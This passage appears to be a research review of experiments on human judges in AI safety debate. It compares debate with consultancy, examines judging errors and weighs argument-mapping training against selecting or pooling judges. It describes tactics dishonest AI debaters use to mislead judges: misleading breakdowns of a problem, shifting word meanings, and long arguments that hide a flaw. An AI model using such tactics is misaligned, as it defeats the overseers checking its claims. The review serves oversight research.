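Judges' initial confidence seems to have mattered more. Among judges who began with the wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence but only 33% of those with high confidence. Consultancy was riskier for judges who began with the right answer. When the consultant argued against them, about half switched to the wrong answer.

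The judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancies.

### Unfamiliar science with nothing to check

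*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most recent experiment, and the one that comes closest to showing how ordinary people judge a debate between capable AI systems. It analysed verdicts from 507 people recruited online, each of whom judged one debate or consultancy, across five conditions. The topics were ten areas of science and technology that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and each wrote three arguments of up to 100 words.

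Unlike the story experiments, this one had no hidden text and no software to mark genuine quotations. In one debate, the true answer was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false answer was that it funded early research and then gave up because the idea wasn't viable. The honest debater pointed to Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The dishonest debater replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't work yet. A reader who has heard of Concorde will find this debate easy to judge, but anyone else has only the debaters' conflicting assertions to go on, since participants were instructed not to look anything up.

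In the main debate condition, the accuracy of the 92 participants rose from 41.3% just before the debate to 57.6% after it. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. In the consultancy condition, the accuracy of the 80 participants fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate group's final accuracy was about 9 points higher, but with groups this small, chance could easily produce that difference.

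The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues didn't plan this. They aimed for roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each topic, for example about whether supersonic aircraft exist at all. People with a false general belief tend to get the specific question wrong too. The debate group had more of these people than the consultancy group, and only 20% of them began with the right answer, compared with 37.5% in the consultancy group. Some of the debate group's low start was probably bad luck, and a group that starts low by luck will tend to improve when asked the same question again.

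Two other conditions help correct for this because their participants also judged a debate alone before discussing it with anyone. Across all three groups, the 324 participants' accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. A gain of about 10 points is therefore a better estimate of these debates' effect than the 16 points in the main condition. By either measure, the judges were still wrong about four times in ten.

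Final accuracy also differed greatly between people with true and false general beliefs. In the main condition, those who held a true general belief were right 70% of the time after the debate. Those who held a false one were right 44% of the time, up from 20% but still worse than guessing.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, but the margin of error runs from 49% to 67%, so they may not have learned anything from the debate that helped them answer the different question.

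### Confident judges, voting and discussion

Confident verdicts were more accurate in this experiment too. Carro and colleagues combined the main debate group with the people who went on to discuss their debate with each other. These judges were right 61% of the time overall, 74% when they put their confidence at 75 or higher, and 75% when they put it at 85 or higher. Only 28% of verdicts reached the higher threshold, so someone who relied on those verdicts alone would have to discard the rest and would still be wrong a quarter of the time.

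The researchers sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had seen the same debate, and calculated what each group would have decided by vote. Simple majority votes were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in the study.

Most of that rise of nearly 20 points comes from the debate. Individual judges in a largely overlapping group were right 61% of the time after the debate, so a majority vote added only a point or two and weighting by confidence added about four. If three people are each right 61% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right about 66% of the time. The actual majorities were right 62.5% of the time. The judges could have shared some mistakes, but with only 72 groups the shortfall could also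 be chance.

Discussing a debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In one condition, 127 people judged a debate and then talked it over online in small groups for up to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, 105 people discussed the debate with two AI models, each arguing for a different answer. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change well within the range of chance.

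### Why the percentages aren't comparable

| Study | Before or without help | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% (debate), 51% (consultancy) | 49% | 58% |

The studies in this table differ most in what the judge could check. In the story experiments, a genuine quotation was a fact that both debaters had to accept, and 81% of the judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues said they relied mostly on quotations. Carro's judges had no such facts to rely on, so the table doesn't show that Khan's judges were 30 points better than Carro's, or that people have become worse at judging since 2024.

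The questions also differed. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every careful reader of the story had answered correctly, so each had a clear answer in the text. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements and made the false ones as plausible as they could, and no outside expert checked them.

The studies also used different kinds of judges. Michael's were mostly competitive debaters, Khan's had passed a selection process and practiced for weeks, and Carro's were members of the public who judged only once. The studies also measured their baselines differently. Rahman and Carro asked the same people before and after, whereas Khan's 60% comes from a separate set of questions.

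The gap between debate and consultancy within each study is a fairer comparison, because both procedures used similar judges and questions. The gap was 9 or 10 points in all four studies. I wouldn't conclude much from this consistency, since the gap also depends on how well the consultant lies, and it disappeared in Michael and colleagues' study when GPT-4 did the arguing.

### How much could training add?

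Judges had the least room to improve in the story experiments. Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have reached only about 92.5%, because some questions were faulty or ambiguous. Their judges reached 84%, about 8.5 points lower. In nine of the wrong verdicts, the judge had missed a clear argument. If training had corrected all nine, accuracy would have risen to 90%.

Judges in Khan's experiment scored 12 points below perfect. Mistakes that the researchers attributed to the judge, including accidental clicks, account for at most about 4 of those points. The rest came from weak debaters or from answers that were hard to prove with a quotation. A sharper judge might still have judged some of those debates correctly, for instance by noticing that the dishonest side's quotations didn't support its answer either. So 4 points is a reasonable guess at how much better judging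 could add, but not a strict limit.

Judges in the other two experiments had much more room to improve, about 30 points in Rahman's and 41 or 42 in Carro's. We don't know how much of that gap training could close, because neither study measured how well an excellent judge would do with the same transcripts. Rahman's debaters cited sources, so careful reading might often have been enough to reach the right answer. In Carro's debates, a judge could reason perfectly and still not know the relevant facts, such as whether Concorde ever carried passengers.

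Differences between judges give another way to estimate the benefit, because if some people are much better at judging than others, there is probably a skill that others could learn. In Michael's study, the two best judges were right in all 36 of their debates, and each judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Luck exaggerates these differences, since the judges averaged only about eight debates each, and someone who is right 84% of the time has a one in four chance of getting all eight right.

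Michael and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates skill from luck. By its estimates, a typical judge would be right in 86% of debates between people, a judge one standard deviation better in 90%, and a judge one standard deviation worse in 79%. These figures are rough because they are based on so few mistakes.

The Princeton mapping seminar raised LSAT scores by about 0.37 standard deviations. If a similar course raised judging skill by the same number of standard deviations, a typical judge in Michael's study would go from 86% to 88% accuracy. The same improvement in skill would take a judge from 59%, the average after Carro's debates, to about 63%. Both figures optimistically assume that the whole benefit carries over from short written arguments to debates. But members of the public probably differ in skill more than a university debate team does, which would make the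 benefit larger.

The other studies reveal less about individual skill. Khan and colleagues found that judges differed less in debate than in consultancy, where some were much easier to fool than others. But the researchers had already removed the people who disagreed most with the rest. Carro's participants judged only one debate each, which is too few to tell skill from luck. People who were less confident beforehand seemed to gain slightly more from the debate, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

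None of these experiments compared judges who had learned to analyse arguments with judges who hadn't. Michael's judges all took part in the same programme, where they got feedback and advice on questioning. Khan's judges all went through the same training phase before the test. Carro's participants had no lesson in how to judge a debate, so their results are the nearest thing to a baseline for untrained people.

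## Which judging errors could argument mapping prevent?

Argument mapping should help most when a judge loses track of who has answered what, and less when the judge already favours one answer. It can do little when the judge doesn't know whether a crucial claim is true, or when nobody can find the flaw in a long argument. No experiment has tested this on judges trained in mapping, so most of these conclusions are inferences from how each error arises.

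### Losing track of the argument

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) reports on debates between people that a team at OpenAI ran in 2019, including what went wrong. It describes debates about short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other argued for a worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time.

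The early debates, in which people could write whatever they liked, didn't work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or changed the subject. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and then asked a new question. Judges struggled to remember which objections the debaters had addressed.

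A map seems well suited to this problem because an unanswered objection has nothing beneath it. The judge would also see that a question about the word "varying" isn't a rebuttal, just as the auditor in the Harnley debate didn't answer the point about late payment.

The OpenAI team changed the format instead of training the judges. Debaters had to make their case in two to four short claims and object to specific claims of their opponent's. Each later round took up one disputed objection from the round before, until the judge had only a narrow point to decide. In effect, the debaters built an argument map and followed one branch to the end. The team gives no accuracy figures for the new format, so nobody knows how much it helped. But if debaters already separate their claims this way, judges have less to gain from learning to do it themselves.

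Mapping offers less protection against a debater who controls how the question is framed. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down wrongly, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. A judge who maps such a case faithfully will copy the misleading breakdown. The best defence is to look for missing premises, because true claims can only lead to a false conclusion if some unstated step is wrong.

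People may also overlook contradictions within a single argument. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) asked 152 Americans to rate 75-word arguments about politics. Some arguments supported their conclusion, then contradicted it, then supported it again. Participants rated these below consistent arguments but above arguments that mainly reported a famous person's or organisation's opinion. A map would make the contradiction hard to miss by showing it as an objection to the argument's own conclusion. However, participants may have noticed the contradiction and still had a good reason to prefer the inconsistent arguments, which contained real evidence, to the appeals to authority, which contained very little.

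### Words that change meaning

The OpenAI debaters had trouble with ambiguity when they had to defend specific claims. In a version of the ice puzzle, a dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

In this argument, "the iceberg" has two meanings. If it means only the ice, the iceberg does displace more water, because more of the ice is now below the waterline. But the ice and the trapped air together displaced just as much before, so the tub doesn't overflow. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater can use whichever meaning suits the part of the argument under attack.

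A judge wouldn't catch this by applying the Rabbit Rule and the Holding Hands rule, because they only compare words. The judge would have to write out what "the iceberg" means in each box and notice that no single meaning makes both steps true. Mapping courses teach people to state claims precisely, so a trained judge might manage it. But Barnes and colleagues found that judges didn't reliably follow even when the honest debater pointed out the switch, and they expect the problem to be worse with less familiar concepts.

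Their remedy is cross-examination. Developers can save a copy of an AI debater at the moment it makes a statement, and its opponent can question that copy later. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't tell which answer will turn out to be convenient. Suppose the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air:

- If the copy answers no, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflowing.
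- If the copy answers yes, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases.
- If the copy answers differently when asked again, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team imitated the procedure, for example by returning to an earlier round when an answer surprised the opponent. They report that cross-examination seemed to help, but again they give no figures.

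A trained judge could do part of this job by spotting the ambiguous word and asking about it. But a debater answering mid-debate, unlike a saved copy, can tell which meaning is useful at that point.

### Prior beliefs

People tend to think an argument is better when they agree with its conclusion. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) asked people how strongly they believed political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and then had them rate arguments about those claims. People rated good arguments above bad ones, but their own beliefs had a larger effect on the ratings. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that the effect of beliefs was roughly three times as large as the effect of argument quality in the first experiment.

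The third experiment included pairs of arguments that used essentially the same sentences in a different order to reach opposite conclusions. Left- and right-leaning participants each preferred the version that matched their politics. On a map, the two versions would have almost the same boxes below the conclusion, with the reasons and objections swapped. A judge who mapped both would probably realise that the evidence was the same.

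The more strongly people believe or disbelieve a conclusion, the more this affects how they rate arguments for it. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up in which 112 people rated good arguments 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones on a six-point scale. Each extra point of agreement with the conclusion, on a seven-point scale, added 0.20 to the rating. Ratings therefore differed by 1.2 points between total disbelief and total belief, but a two-point difference in belief added 0.4, less than the difference in quality. Judges with no strong opinion, such as those who read debates about obscure short stories, have little of this bias for training to remove.

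Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues also note that using prior beliefs isn't necessarily irrational. If an argument concludes that the Earth is flat, a reader is right to suspect a mistake before finding one. But a judge can go wrong by counting the same belief twice, once as a reason to favour an answer and again as a reason to think that the evidence for it is strong.

Mapping could reduce this double counting, because it makes the judge consider separately whether each claim is true and how much it would support the conclusion if it were. But the deductive logic experiments by Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that people can learn to assess an argument and still fall back on what sounds right when asked what they believe. A biased judge could also draw a biased map, for example by filling in missing premises with sensible claims for one side and foolish ones for the other.

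Judges may also favour an answer simply because an AI system gave it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested this with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and an invented language called Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. The procedure was as follows:

1. Participants stated how likely they thought each answer was.
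2. They read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was right most of the time. It was in fact right 75% of the time.
3. They stated their probabilities again.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final verdict.

On average, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. One participant explained that they had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer". Failing to find an objection is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one if one existed, and 20 minutes in an unfamiliar area of law may not be enough.

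Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. The list didn't help, as those who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Mapping might fail in the same way, because a map is also meant to direct a judge to the claims that need checking. But the list was poor. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

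Showing people the opposing case was more promising. In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question a weaker model, GPT-3.5, and first gave half of them its arguments for both answers. Those people were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could easily be chance. But on questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong when asked directly, people who had seen both arguments were significantly more accurate. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, debate already gives judges some protection against this bias by showing them the opposing case, and mapping could help only by adding to that protection.

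### Confidence, fluency and length

Debaters' style seems to cause relatively few judging errors. It was a rare cause in Michael and colleagues' study, and Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, found that readers' prior beliefs affected persuasion more than the debaters' use of language did. Neither result shows that judges could resist an AI system that was much better at rhetoric than any human debater.

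Mapping should make judges less likely to be misled by an argument's length, because a map leaves out repetition and filler. But length can still mislead a judge who counts boxes instead of rating the strength of each reason. Summarising can also remove useful information. If a debater writes that a letter "may" date from 1849 and the judge writes that it does, the map makes the evidence look stronger than the debater claimed.

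### Not knowing whether a premise is true

An argument map can show a judge which factual question would settle a debate, but the judge still has to find the answer.

In one Lojban question from Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, judges had to choose the better of two translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The translations differed in a single word, so a judge who noticed this could ignore the grammar and look up *klaku* and *krixa*.

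Questions about evidence law were harder to narrow down. One participant found several exceptions to the hearsay rule that seemed to allow a piece of evidence, and wrongly concluded that a court would admit it. To find the mistake, the participant would have needed to know more about when those exceptions apply. An argument map can mark the premise that the exceptions apply as doubtful, but it can't supply the legal knowledge needed to check it.

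The 192 people in the experiment also took four tests of numeracy and logical reasoning. Their accuracy correlated with numeracy (0.25) and with a test of formal logic (0.15), but not significantly with the other two tests. These correlations are weak, but each person answered only four of the main questions, so luck had a large effect on their scores. The real link between reasoning ability and accuracy could be considerably stronger.

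Research skill may matter more. Recchia and colleagues also gave the 48 questions to ten people who searched the web without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people in the main experiment, but two of them got 43 and 42 right, more than anyone in that experiment. Those two may have done well because they were good at finding information, which a mapping course wouldn't teach.

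Debate can supply some of the missing facts. The OpenAI team told judges to assume that at least one debater was honest, so they could accept any claim both debaters agreed on. A judge could mark those claims on a map and concentrate on the rest. If the verdict then depends on a disputed claim that nobody can check, such as whether Concorde ever carried passengers, the judge should stay close to 50%. Mapping might therefore improve calibration on these questions even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

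### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

The last problem the OpenAI team found persisted despite the narrower format and cross-examination. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes long arguments for false conclusions in which only a few steps are wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but doesn't know which steps are wrong, and can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere.

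Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is about whether a very large number can be divided evenly by any smaller number except 1. The honest debater proves that it can, using a standard test that doesn't reveal the divisors. The dishonest debater claims that there are no divisors below a certain size and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to find a divisor, which is far harder than running the test. Barnes and Christiano think judges could learn to distrust this particular argument. But they believe that, for every physics question they studied, debaters could make a less obvious argument of the same kind.

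A judge can't reject an argument just for being long, because honest arguments can be long too. A dishonest debater can also claim that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Nearly every step the judge checks will look right, whether the argument is honest or dishonest.

The researchers had already drawn these arguments as trees, with each claim above the claims it depended on. They still saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every claim, because nothing near the top of the tree showed which half contained it. Poor reasoning is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the team eventually accepted only judges who correctly answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test.

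Suppose an argument has 50 steps, the conclusion needs all of them, and each looks 99% likely to be right. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.99^50, or about 61%. A judge who checks one step at a time and finds each almost certain could easily believe the conclusion is almost certain too. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, the judge would have to be about 99.8% sure of every step.

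The argument's structure matters as well as its length. If the same 50 steps formed two separate arguments of 25 steps, either of which would be enough to support the conclusion, each would have about a 78% chance of being sound, and the chance that at least one was sound would be about 95%. A correct map would keep a judge from mistaking co-premises for separate reasons, the most common error among Twardy's students. A judge who made that mistake could be 95% confident when they should be only 61% confident.

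But the map wouldn't show which step is faulty. If exactly one of the 50 steps is wrong, a judge with time to check ten at random has only a 20% chance of checking the faulty one. The map also gives 61% for an honest argument of the same shape, so the judge can't use it to tell which debater is lying.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust only arguments that are short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. A trained judge might be better at recognising which arguments meet that standard, and at withholding a confident verdict when one doesn't. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, a format that addresses the problem by changing the debate rather than training the judge.

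Software might help judges find the faulty step. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) introduces a program that diagrams an AI model's reasoning and flags steps that look wrong. Its developers interviewed 16 users and report that the program helped them find errors more effectively than plain text did. But the flags, rather than the diagram, may explain much of the benefit, and the software could also miss a flaw that an expert debater can't find.

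### Could a tidy map make judges too confident?

A finished map looks like a careful analysis even if it leaves out the most important premise, so judges might become more confident without becoming more accurate. Similarly, 20 minutes of research made participants in Recchia and colleagues' study more confident in wrong answers.

The closest test of this is *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), in which 204 people answered reasoning questions with help from an AI model that explained its answers in either text or an argument map. On verbal questions, the maps improved people's trust calibration, meaning they were better at relying on the AI when it was right and doubting it when it was wrong. The benefit was larger on hard questions and among people who scored higher on analytical thinking. On visual questions, the maps made trust calibration worse.

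This is mildly reassuring because debates are verbal. But the AI model drew the maps, no opponent challenged its reasoning, and the participants received no training. Judges who draw their own maps might check the argument more thoroughly or become more attached to the result.

People also misjudged which format helped them. They found maps more tiring and less satisfying on verbal questions, where maps helped, and more engaging on visual questions, where maps did harm. So judges who say a mapping course has improved their verdicts could easily be wrong.

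Another difficulty is that a map small enough to read comfortably may leave out the step that is wrong. When Wang and colleagues asked ten people how to improve an early design, one suggested a limit of three or four layers with three to five boxes in each, or about 20 boxes at most. Barnes and Christiano's trees for honest physics arguments had around 30 claims, even though less than half of the argument was drawn.

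### Where mapping should help

In this table, "inference" marks an answer that nobody has tested directly.

| Error | Should mapping help? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing an unanswered objection or an irrelevant reply | Yes (inference) | Barnes and colleagues found that judges lost track of objections in free-form debates |
| Missing a change in a word's meaning | Sometimes (inference) | Judges often missed the change even when the honest debater explained it; cross-examination seemed to help |
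| Favouring an answer because of a prior belief | A little (inference) | Recchia and colleagues found that seeing both arguments helped when the AI was wrong, but a list of things to check didn't help |
| Being swayed by confidence, fluency or length | Probably, if the judge doesn't count boxes (inference) | Style explained few of the mistakes in Michael and colleagues' debates |
| Not knowing whether a key premise is true | Not with accuracy, perhaps with calibration (inference) | Accuracy was only weakly related to reasoning tests, though the measure was noisy |
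| Accepting a long argument with a hidden flaw | It can show that the argument is fragile (inference), but not where the flaw is | Barnes and Christiano drew such arguments as trees and saw no easy way to find the flaw |
| Trusting a tidy map too much | Mapping could cause this error (inference) | Wang and colleagues found that maps improved trust calibration on verbal questions and worsened it on visual ones |

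## How does judge training compare with other ways to improve verdicts?

No published experiment appears to have taught people argument mapping and then measured how accurately they judge debates. Several alternatives to training have better evidence, and most cost less. For example, choosing judges with a short test might raise accuracy as much as a semester of argument mapping. Training makes the most sense for people who will judge hundreds of debates, and it could be combined with the other methods.

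### The nearest things to a direct test

The judges in Michael and colleagues' study learned after every debate whether they had been right. In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman, who worked on the study, said this kind of feedback effectively trains the judge. The judges were students who came in for several hours a week over several months and talked a lot about how to judge carefully. They still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions, and Bowman saw no easy way to get rid of those mistakes.

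The study had no comparison group of judges working without feedback, so it can't show how much the feedback helped. Alicia Parrish's *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) gives a rough idea of what practice can do. People's accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. The rise was similar whatever help they received, and may only mean they got used to the task.

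This matters for any test of mapping, because people who spend 100 hours on a mapping course could have spent those hours judging debates and then learning which answers were right. The course is worth taking only if it teaches them more about judging than that practice would.

Bowman hopes to train judges on subjects where somebody can check the answer, then have them judge much harder ones, but calls it a big open question whether their skill would carry over. Bowman also wants judges to stay at 50%, even when one debater has clearly argued better, unless that debater has given a fully satisfactory case. This strict rule leaves more debates undecided but takes only minutes to teach.

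Students have also drawn argument maps during debates. *Exploring the Effects of Argument Map-Supported Online Group Debate Activities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a course at Zhejiang University in China in which 42 students debated weekly for five weeks. The two sides built a shared map online, with rebuttals backed by evidence in burgundy boxes, supporting points backed by evidence in blue, and anything without evidence in white.

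The researchers rated the depth of critical thinking in students' writing, and the ratings rose over the five weeks. The study had no control group, and nobody judged which side was right. Most topics, such as whether preschool should be compulsory, had no known answer. The shared map is still an interesting idea for AI debate, because each side could correct the other's account of the argument and the judge could see at once which points lacked evidence.

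*An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* (Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues, 2004) tested whether diagramming an argument helps people see its faults. The 22 participants worked in a research company's intelligence analysis group. Each read an article of nearly 2,000 words that looked reasonable but had serious gaps, such as obvious objections it ignored. They rated how sound the argument was, spent about 24 minutes on a tutorial, diagrammed the argument using Stephen Toulmin's categories, and rated it again.

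Participants who had read an article on American health care became more critical of it, by 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but those who had read an article on the Saudi monarchy did not. The health care result only just reached statistical significance, on a one-sided test. The study had no control group, so participants may also have become more critical because they looked at the article a second time.

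The diagrams varied widely. Those for the Saudi article had between 10 and 39 parts. Two judges with so little training could therefore map the same debate very differently.

### Trials that measured analysts' conclusions

Supporters of argument mapping hope it will help judges reach more accurate conclusions, and intelligence agencies have hoped the same of structured methods for their analysts. The best-known of these methods is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Analysts draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rate how well each piece fits each hypothesis. They favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

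In one trial, researchers randomly assigned 50 British analysts either to learn and use ACH or to work however they liked. The analysts had to estimate the probability that a person belonged to each of four fictional tribes, using 12 clues such as the person's age and languages. On average, the ACH group's estimates were off by 26 percentage points and the other group's by 21. Random guesses would have been off by 33. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that ACH helped.

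The ACH group got better at judging how useful each clue was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the clues' true usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group, but their conclusions were no more accurate. The same could happen to a judge who learns to map a debate well but has no better way of turning the map into a verdict.

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method that breaks a probability calculation into smaller steps. Neither improved accuracy, but there were large gains from combining several people's estimates and from adjusting each person's estimates to obey the rules of probability.

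Debate judges would benefit less from that adjustment because most debates have only two answers. In the British trial, the probabilities that analysts gave for the four tribes added up to well over 100%, so scaling them down removed a lot of error. When the analysts had only two options, their probabilities already added up to nearly 100%.

These results are discouraging for mapping but not decisive. ACH requires analysts to ignore evidence in favour of a hypothesis when they add up the ratings, which throws away useful information. Argument maps, by contrast, include reasons on both sides. The tribe problem was also an exercise in probability and contained no misleading arguments.

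Structured methods look much better when researchers measure the quality of the reasoning. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) describes a large study in which groups of analysts wrote reports on an online platform, using a new method called Contending Analyses. Their reports were better reasoned than those analysts wrote with their usual tools, with an effect size of 1.37 (Cohen's d, normally measured in within-group standard deviations). But a well-reasoned report can still reach a false conclusion. The platform also combined group work with the new method, so either could explain the improvement.

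### More time and more questions

There is little evidence that giving judges more time improves their verdicts. In the single-turn experiment, most people answered before their 90 seconds ran out, and those who took longer on average were no more accurate. Extra time could still help, since the slower people may have taken longer because they were struggling.

What people read seems to have mattered more than training. Those who said they had read the excerpts from the text were more accurate than those who said they hadn't, but whether they read the debaters' arguments made no significant difference. A judge with more time should probably spend it checking evidence.

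Letting judges ask questions has also had disappointing results. Judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment did equally well without being able to ask them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found no significant benefit in a preliminary test with an AI judge. Questions could still help when a judge has misunderstood something, as in the early debate about P and BPP.

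Requiring a minimum number of rounds might improve verdicts more than training judges would. In a third of the debates that Michael's judges got wrong, the judge stopped after one round or right after changing sides. Requiring one more round would add a few minutes to each debate and require no training, although some of those judges might still have been wrong.

### Choosing better judges

To compare how much time training and selection take, suppose judging a debate takes ten minutes. The debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment were at most 600 words. Cheikes's participants took about 20 minutes to read and rate an article three times that length, which suggests about seven minutes for a debate, plus a little time to decide.

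If judging skill follows a bell curve, the better half of a group averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. The Princeton mapping seminar raised LSAT scores by about 0.37 standard deviations. So even if that whole benefit carried over to judging debates, an organisation that could identify the better half of its candidates would gain about twice as much by using only those candidates as by training everyone.

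No test identifies the better judges perfectly, but one whose scores had a correlation of 0.46 with true judging skill would be enough to match the seminar. Michael and colleagues' rough estimate of how much judges differ implies that about 11 practice debates per candidate would give that correlation. Testing two candidates for each one hired would take 22 debates, or less than four hours, compared with about 100 hours for the seminar.

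This calculation makes selection look very attractive, but it has limits:

- The estimate of how much judges differ comes from only 19 people.
- Selection needs spare candidates, who may be scarce if the debates require specialist knowledge.
- The people who judge debates about short stories best may not be the best at judging debates about chemistry.
- Selection can't remove a mistake that nearly everyone makes, whereas training at least might.

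An organisation could both select judges and train them. Bowman expects that debate might need only a very small group of heavily trained judges, because developers would use it to check safety and other important claims rather than offer it to the public. Choosing that group carefully would avoid giving 100 hours of training to people who are unlikely to judge well.

### What would 100 hours of training buy?

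The Princeton seminar took each student about eight and a half hours a week for 12 weeks, or about 102 hours in total. At ten minutes per debate, a judge could give about 612 extra verdicts in that time.

The table shows how accurate those verdicts might be if judges make their mistakes independently and decide by majority vote. A single judge starts at 59% accuracy, the average after Carro's debates, and would reach about 63% if the seminar's whole benefit carried over.

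| Judges | Training, in hours | Judging time per debate | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained | 0 | 10 minutes | 59% |
| Three untrained | 0 | 30 minutes | 63% |
| One trained | 102 | 10 minutes | 63% |
| Seven untrained | 0 | 70 minutes | 69% |
| Three trained | 306 | 30 minutes | 69% |

One trained judge would therefore be about as accurate as three untrained ones, and would save 20 minutes of judging time per debate. The time saved would equal the time spent on training after 306 debates, or only 51 hours of judging. Training is reasonable for someone who judges debates as a job, but not for someone who will judge 20.

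The total time needed for training is higher. The seminar had three instructors for 15 students, so class time alone took about seven hours of an instructor's time per student, and writing detailed comments added to that. Trained judges may also need to draw a map to get the benefit. Cheikes's participants spent 44 minutes diagramming an article, so a 600-word debate might take about 15 minutes. A trained judge would then save only five minutes per debate compared with three untrained ones, and it would take about 1,200 debates to recover the time spent on training.

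The benefit is also much less certain than the cost. If only half the benefit carried over, a trained judge would reach about 61% accuracy, still lower than that of three untrained judges.

Pooling may also fall short of the figures in the table, because judges can make the same mistakes, and simple majority votes added little in Carro's experiment. But researchers have at least measured how pooling affects debate verdicts, which nobody has done for mapping.

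Pooling verdicts can do harm when most judges are wrong. In Carro's main debate condition, people who began with a false general belief about the topic were right only 44% of the time after the debate. If three such people voted and made their mistakes independently, their majority verdict would be right about 41% of the time. Training could help by bringing judges above 50%, but a benefit the size of the Princeton seminar's would raise them only to about 48%. Adding judges who don't share the false belief would probably help more.

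### Maps drawn by software

Judges could also use maps made by AI models, which can now diagram a page of reasoning in moments. This would save both the training and the 15 minutes per debate.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested something similar with 125 people. Each participant read ten solutions to school maths problems, decided whether each was correct, and if not, identified the faulty step. The solutions had between four and seven steps, and 90% of those in the researchers' collection contained a planted error. Participants saw the solutions in one of four formats:

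| Format | Errors found | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive lines of code | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

People who used the diagram found 12 percentage points more errors than those who read plain text, and were slightly faster. But interactive text, which showed one step at a time and highlighted important numbers in colour, accounted for 7 of those points, so the diagram itself may have added only about 5.

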